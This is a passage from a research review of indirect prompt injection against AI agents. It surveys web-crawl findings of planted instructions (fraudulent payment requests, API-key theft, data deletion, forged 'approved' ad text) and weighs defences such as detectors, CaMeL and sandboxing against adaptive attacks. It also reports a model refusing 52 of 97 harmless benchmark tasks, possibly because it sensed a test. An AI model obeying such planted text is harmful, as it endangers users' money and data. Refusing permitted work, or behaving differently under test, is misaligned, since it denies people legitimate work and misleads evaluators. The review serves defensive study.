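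Shifat and colleagues found no new class of weakness at the code level. Code injection was the most common in the full set of 295, with 24 cases. Command injection and unsafe deserialization, in which a program turns untrusted stored data into working objects, had 22 each. Web developers have dealt with all three for decades. This supports Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's argument that the model often just gives outsiders a new way to reach an old flaw.

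The finding applies to package code, though, not whole applications. If a model follows instructions in a hostile email and every component works as intended, there may be no faulty code for an advisory to describe. Flaws in hosted products such as ChatGPT also mostly fall outside a database of packages. Shifat and colleagues add that the advisories have no field for whether a model was involved, so people had to read them one by one.

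### Attacks in research papers

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) at the security company Palo Alto Networks counted attacks in the research literature. They had a language model extract every attack mentioned in 932 papers from 2023 to the first half of 2026. Merging different names for the same attack reduced the 6,366 mentions to 2,521 groups.

Much of this literature reuses earlier work. One jailbreak method, GCG, appears under 29 names in 376 papers. At most 1,133 of the 2,521 groups were new when their papers introduced them, and some of those may be old attacks under new names.

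Jailbreaks are the most common pattern, with 1,350 attack groups compared with 267 for prompt injection. As applications gained tools between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the share of attack groups aimed at a model's safety training fell from 92% to 74%, while the share aimed at hijacking a system or its tools rose from 5% to 16%.

The researchers then sorted attacks into 507 types and placed them in a grid with four rows for the attacker's possible targets: safety training, control of a system or its tools, private information, and the availability of the service. The six columns are the defences an attack can get around. Of the 49 types of indirect injection, 45 are meant to take control of a system or its tools, and four are meant to disrupt the service.

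That leaves none for stealing information, even though data theft is the most common outcome in the incidents that Brodt and colleagues collected. This is partly because any attack that succeeds by making the model act is classified as hijacking, including one that makes it send a file to a stranger. The 45 types therefore include attacks that other researchers would call data theft.

The catalogue also has gaps. The researchers had no paper for 106 of the 507 types and added those themselves. One of these is injection through calendar invitations, which Nassi and colleagues had demonstrated on Gemini in 2025. Iyer and colleagues also checked their collection against 26 relevant attack papers cited in an independent survey and found that it included only eight.

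They also used the grid to examine three main benchmarks: HarmBench, which tests jailbreaks, and the agent benchmarks InjecAgent and AgentDojo. Together these cover at most six of the 24 cells, or 25% if every cell is treated as equally important. Coverage is about 80% when counted by attack type, because the benchmarks test the kinds of attack that researchers have studied most.

The empty row for disrupted services matters whichever count is used, because a model can score perfectly on all three benchmarks and still be vulnerable to an attack that runs up its owner's bill.

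### Injected text on the open web

Public web pages offer the best chance of measuring what people do outside laboratories, because anyone can search them for injected text. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as different ways of telling a model to ignore its instructions.

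The search produced 27,860 matches, but more than half were harmless, such as tutorials or news stories about prompt injection. Harmless pages can be hard to tell from malicious ones. For example, *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), an article by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, discusses malicious prompts for educational purposes and opens with a request that AI agents not follow them.

Khodayari and colleagues checked the matches through a mix of grouping and reading, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The injections came from 285 of 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

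| Who put the text there | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Someone supplying content, such as a job advertisement | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| A user writing a comment or post | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

In the attack on the Comet browser, a stranger hid instructions in a comment on somebody else's site. The archive contains very few injections of this kind. Most injections in the archive come from the people who run the site, and more than half of those are in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and visitors never see.

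Two search engines for internet-connected machines added 3,312 injections, for a total of 15,387. 54 templates account for 95% of them. The most common template is a request for random numbers, which appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Another, found on 1,018 hosts, is meant to make the model repeat a fixed phrase forever.

About 4,000 of the injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI tools, and about 3,000 were meant to reveal which visitors were bots. About 1,500 were meant to improve or damage a reputation, for example by presenting the page as the only trustworthy source. Many of the people responsible evidently see themselves as defending their websites.

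Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found attempt an override. That figure was almost inevitable, because many of the phrases they searched for were overrides. The search would miss a planted fact, or a false but plausible rule like those that worked best in poisoned tool descriptions, because neither contains such a phrase. The total number of injections they found is therefore a minimum, and the 99% figure gives little idea of how common overrides are compared with other patterns.

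The researchers tested the injections in 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarise a web page. The highest success rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the injections worked in 0.2 to 1.1% of trials. Attacks that researchers tune to a target succeed far more often, but nobody had tuned these. Even with a low success rate, an injection can work many times if many AI tools read the website.

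Google's researchers drew on an even larger store of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month, including blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Particle News' *Researchers confirm 10 live indirect prompt injections targeting AI agents* says Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Particle News is only a news aggregator, and the percentage doesn't show how many injections there were to start with.

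### Pranks, self-promotion and attempted fraud

In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint published *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, in which Sewani describes ten examples from live websites. Forcepoint presents all ten as attacks, but they are a mixed group, judging by what the text asks for.

| Apparent purpose | What the text asks an AI tool to do | Pages |
|---|---|---|
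| Blocking or teasing AI tools | Refuse to discuss the page and write a poem about corn; give a refusal message | 2 |
| Self-promotion | Send users to the site; credit its author and mention his consulting work | 2 |
| Getting money | Send $5,000 through PayPal; make a donation through a payment link | 2 |
| Getting secrets or access | Hand over an API key; open the site's administration page | 2 |
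| Destroying data | Delete what looks like a backup folder | 1 |
| Unclear | Change the output, perhaps as a test | 1 |

Even within these groups, the intent can be hard to judge. The author who asked for an API key also told AI tools not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle, and may only have wanted to stop people from solving the puzzle with AI. The author who asked for a refusal message labelled the text "AI funnies" in the page's source code. Sewani thinks the label was meant to reassure anyone who inspected the code, but it may have been a joke. The self-promoting author also asked for the word "cows" to appear repeatedly in any summary.

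The two requests for money are harder to explain as jokes. One gave a PayPal address, an exact amount and the buttons to press. It would work only on an agent that could make payments and didn't ask its user first. The evidence is text on web pages and doesn't include an agent that obeyed it, although Sewani writes that every case ends with a real action.

Unit 42 found a clearer attempt at fraud in December 2025. A page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments also contained hidden text for AI systems that review advertisements. In that text, the scammers announced new system instructions, claimed that a compliance team had already checked the advertisement, and repeated the word "approved". This is forged structure, much like the fake completions of 2022. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such text had fooled a working review system.

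Across all the pages it examined, Unit 42 identified 22 techniques for writing and hiding injections. It grades attacks by the attacker's apparent intent, from low (such as a request to include a flan recipe) to critical (such as an attempt to destroy data). It chose intent because defenders rarely see whether an injection worked, so an attack can be rated critical even if it did no damage.

### Known losses

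Brodt and colleagues call Freysa's $47,000 payout the first real financial impact of this kind of attack, though the money was a prize.

They also mention aixbt, an AI agent that trades cryptocurrency and lost about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000, in March 2025. One news report they cite says somebody tricked the agent into sending the money. Another, from The Block, says a hacker had gained access to its dashboard. If The Block is right, the theft was a conventional break-in and may not have required misleading the model.

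Criminal use is much better documented for skills and software packages, such as the malicious skills on ClawHub and the altered version of Cline. These attacks put files on a registry or a victim's computer, where investigators can find and count them. If a web page causes an assistant to give a misleading summary, the summary may be the only evidence, and its reader has no particular reason to report it.

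## Defences and what they stopped, 2022 to 2026

Developers have built defences meant to keep injected instructions from reaching the model, make the model ignore them, or prevent harm if the model obeys them. The earliest defences only changed the wording of the prompt, which takes almost no effort. The most restrictive ones rebuild the application around the model and prevent the model from doing some of the work people want.

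### Reminders and marked text

In 2022, Goodside tried putting quotation marks around the input and warning the model, but both defences failed almost at once. Two later defences refine the same ideas. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result, so that it is the last thing the model reads. Spotlighting marks or encodes outside text to make its origin more obvious to the model.

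Neither spotlighting nor repeating the user's request makes an agent worse at its tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that GPT-4o completed 61% of AgentDojo user tasks under attack with no defence, 66% with spotlighting and 70% with the request repeated. Some of the remaining failures come from the benchmark's design. In one task the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injection has replaced the text of the bill, so even an agent that ignores the attack cannot complete the task.

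### Detectors

A detector is a second, usually small model that reads incoming text and flags likely injections. In the same AgentDojo tests, a detector cut GPT-4o's completed tasks to 32%.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on tasks that are harder for both agents and detectors. The 60 tasks take seven steps on average, and the agent has to revise its plan along the way. Web pages and emails also contain instructions that the agent should follow, such as a request to log in before paying. The table shows results for the nine defences tested on GPT-4o. All the attacks used AgentDojo's default message.

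| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63% | 56% | 31% |
| Spotlighting | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| PromptGuard 2 (detector) | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| Tool Filter (limits actions) | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| Progent (limits actions) | 7% | 6% | 2% |
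| DRIFT (limits actions) | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| CaMeL (limits actions) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Protect AI and PIGuard detectors stopped nearly every attack, but they couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones, so the agent completed almost no tasks. PromptGuard 2 let more attacks through. When it flagged something, it discarded the entire tool result, including information the agent needed, and the task completion rate fell from 60% to 21%. An attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working could therefore plant text that the detector is sure to flag.

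### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which gives the system prompt priority over the user's message, and both priority over text from tools. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of this defence on GPT-4o-mini. Known attacks scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, where 1 means that every attack succeeds.

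StruQ separates the request from the data in the input and trains the model to answer only the request. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answering the user's request over answering an instruction in the data. Meta SecAlign applies this method to the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B.

Meta SecAlign did comparatively well on AgentDyn, completing 55% of the tasks with an attack success rate of 9%. The original Llama model completed only 10% of the tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 12% of the time. Some attacks may have failed because the model could hardly complete any task, including the attacker's, so the small drop from 12% to 9% probably understates what the training achieved.

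### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Researchers had tested most of these defences with a fixed list of known attacks, or with general-purpose programs that search for attack wording without accounting for the defence. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, sees which attempts fail and revises them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against such attackers. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which sell models that need such defences.

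The original evaluations of most of the twelve defences reported attack success rates near zero. Fixed attacks had succeeded in as few as 1% of cases against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and in 2% against Meta SecAlign. The table shows results under adaptive attack for RPO and Circuit Breakers, which defend against jailbreaks, and for the others, which defend against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success rate |
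|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds specially tuned wording to the prompt | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate request and data | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's request | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Above 90% |
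| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a test task involving a secret key | 100% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

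These rates apply to an attacker with a lot of computing power and good feedback. In the tests of detectors, for example, the attack program received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger who sends Nora one email gets no such feedback, though a patient attacker could buy the same product and practise on it. The rates also come from different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove it is the best of the twelve. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of protection because they are easy to add and block unsophisticated attacks.

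### Two models and a changed address

The remaining designs assume that an injection will sometimes fool the model. In April 2023 Willison proposed an assistant with two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads text from outside sources. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output under a label, and the privileged model can use the label to have the output displayed or passed on without reading it.

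Researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in 2025 and found a gap in this design. The quarantined model can return a false value, and the privileged model will use it without seeing it (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

Suppose Nora asks her assistant to find the surveyor's address in his latest email and send him the floor plans. An attacker has forged that email and hidden an instruction in it to give a different address. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

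1. The privileged model reads Nora's request, but not the email, and writes a short program. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model find the address, and sends the plans there.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and records that its text came from outside.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the attacker's address. The injection has worked, but this model can't call a tool or change the program.
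4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so it treats the address as untrusted too.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the rule for outgoing mail, which allows only recipients Nora trusts. The attacker's address isn't among them, so the interpreter stops and asks her.

Willison's original design would have stopped the email from adding a new action, such as forwarding the whole mailbox, but it would still have sent the plans to the attacker. CaMeL catches the change because it tracks where each value came from.

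Narisetty and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with CaMeL and 84% without it. None of the injections that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says only that CaMeL stopped "nearly all" the attacks, probably because its count includes kinds that CaMeL doesn't try to prevent. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

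### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL doesn't protect the content of answers. If Nora asks for the surveyor's bank details and a forged email contains a false account number, the quarantined model will extract that number and the assistant will show it to her. No rule blocks this, because showing her the number isn't a forbidden action. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes such harm, including planted facts and misleading summaries, from what the system defends against.

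The rules also take work to write and keep up to date, and Nora will get a confirmation request from CaMeL even if the surveyor really has a new address. Frequent requests lead users to approve out of habit, which also weakens confirmation prompts in coding assistants. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits that he has trouble thinking through security policies himself.

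Data can also leak without appearing in any message. If a program fetches a web page only when a private value meets some condition, the page's owner learns something about the value from whether the request arrives. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two such leaks in the system it proposes.

CaMeL's largest practical limitation comes from writing the program in advance. It completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with any of the four models in Li and colleagues' main results, because every task required a change of plan. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require one, so the two benchmarks are near opposite extremes. How much this limits a real assistant depends on how often its users' requests can be planned from the start.

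CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less with better models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the reduction in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, using 112 tasks that a coordinating agent shares out among four specialised agents. Using CaMeL in every agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers first had to document the exact format of every tool's results, because the privileged model has to write code for results it hasn't seen.

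They also found that several agents can be insecure together even if each one uses CaMeL. In their demonstration, a user asked the agents to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicants' records from a database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents handled the text as untrusted data, but the coordinator then put it into its request to the third agent. That agent's privileged model treats such requests as coming from its user, so it wrote a program that also emailed the data to the attacker.

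Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this flaw by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, with an interpreter that keeps untrusted values out of the instruction channel. In an adapted version of AgentDojo, average attack success was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with the separate channels. The flaw therefore rarely mattered in this benchmark, whose attacks were not designed to exploit it.

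A plan for an agent that operates a screen has to contain branches, such as what to do if a warning appears. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes "branch steering", in which fake buttons or other visual cues make the agent choose a harmful branch already in its plan. Fixing the plan in advance doesn't prevent this, because the attacker adds no instruction. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 101 tasks for this attack and a defence called COBRA, which limits in advance what each branch may do.

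### Simpler ways to limit the effect

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, of which CaMeL is the most elaborate. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
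|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Very little, but the agent can't work with what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the content of a planned email, but not its recipient |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a limited answer, such as yes or no | Get a false answer about the attacker's own document |
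| Two models | Willison's design | Change a value that the privileged model uses unseen |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the content of answers and permitted messages |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

The last design would have suited the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot. It could have turned Chris Bakke's message into a search for current offers, then written its answer using only those offers.

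All six rule out an assistant that can do anything, and their protection depends on how narrow the permitted data is. In one case study, a coding agent receives outside documentation only as a formal list of functions, with names of up to 30 characters. Willison (2025) suspects that a creative attacker could fit a harmful suggestion into a name of that length.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison covered in November 2025 in his series *Prompt injection*, is a simpler rule for developers. Unless a person supervises it, an agent should have at most two of three properties at a time: it reads untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, or it can change things or communicate externally. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft but also covers damage, such as deleted files. Two properties can still be too many, because an agent that reads strangers'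 text and can publish posts could embarrass its owner without access to any secret.

Sandboxing runs an agent's commands in an isolated environment, and network restrictions limit the addresses it can contact. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend sandboxing for every agent. Both measures work even when the model obeys the attacker, but sandboxing protects only files outside the sandbox, and network restrictions block only addresses that aren't allowed. Claude Cowork ran in a restricted virtual machine and still leaked files through Anthropic's own domain.

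Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have tested defences outside the model mainly with fixed attacks, the same method that made the earlier defences look strong. They ran an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes for the task, and tried to persuade that model to loosen the rules. With a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded less often, at 2.6%. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed from 45% to 27%.

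The researchers work for a company that builds security tools of this type, and they concede that their attack may have been weak. Its disguise seems to have made the agent less likely to obey. This study, at least, did not test Progent against an attack as strong as those that broke the twelve earlier defences.

### The comparison with SQL injection

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, warns against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, since the comparison suggests that a similar cure will be found. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so it can guarantee that a value never runs as a command. A language model only predicts the next token, whether the preceding text was meant as instructions or data. David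 C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can correct an ordinary confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, but in his view they can only reduce the risk from a model and limit the damage. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes somebody's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. If the remaining risk is too high, an LLM may be unsuitable.

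Applied strictly, this rule would stop Nora's assistant from searching her mailbox while it reads a stranger's email, which is much of what she wanted it for.

Narisetty and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the same history. A change of structure protected databases where attempts to recognise hostile input had failed, so they look for a structure outside the model that does the same job. CaMeL comes fairly close for actions, since an email can't add a step to the program, but it has no equivalent protection for the content of an answer. Their practical advice is much the same as that of David C, who also wants ordinary software to restrict what the model can do and cites CaMeL as an early example.

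His argument about tokens explains why current models offer no guarantee. Probes by Ye and colleagues support it, since the models' internal activations followed a text's style more than its role markers. But the argument doesn't establish a minimum success rate for attacks, and a different architecture could weaken its premise, such as ASIDE, which gives instructions and data different representations from the start. The evidence therefore supports little more than "may never".

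### Training and monitoring

AI laboratories don't claim that a complete solution is near. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as calling injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The laboratories argue that training and monitoring can make the risk small enough to tolerate, as banks tolerate some card fraud.

The falling attack success rates in recent system cards support this, as do the results of Peters-Gill and colleagues for agents without CaMeL. Across 949 attacked cases per model, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

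The researchers caution that GPT-5.5's attack success rate of zero may reflect the benchmark's attacks and doesn't show that the model is immune to stronger ones. Li and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models on AgentDojo's public attack message. A model can also have a low rate because it is weak. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's rate was 2.1%, but it completed only 28% of the harmless tasks.

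Cautious models can also refuse harmless work. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the same benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues think it may have recognised that it was in a security test, in which case it would refuse less in ordinary use.

David C also recommends monitoring. An attacker usually needs several attempts, and failed tool calls may reveal the early ones. Monitoring works best against someone who experiments on the victim's own system, because an attacker who has practised on a private copy may need only one attempt. The tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn measure whether an attack succeeds, not whether anyone would have noticed it in time, so they can't show how much monitoring helps.

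### Ordinary flaws with known remedies

A third view is that much of the damage depends on conventional weaknesses that developers already know how to fix. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian hold this view, and the advisories that Shifat and colleagues studied support it.

In Nagaraja and Bahsi's model of a healthcare assistant, stolen passwords, attacks on the language model and prompt injections often led through the same few points in the system, so one well-placed control could obstruct several kinds of attack. The researchers estimated these results from severity scores for known software flaws, and made assumptions where no comparable flaw was on record.

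The argument is strongest for attacks that need a flaw in the product, such as Copilot's permission to edit its own settings. It is weaker when the harmful action is a normal product feature, such as sending email, or when the assistant only repeats a planted fact.
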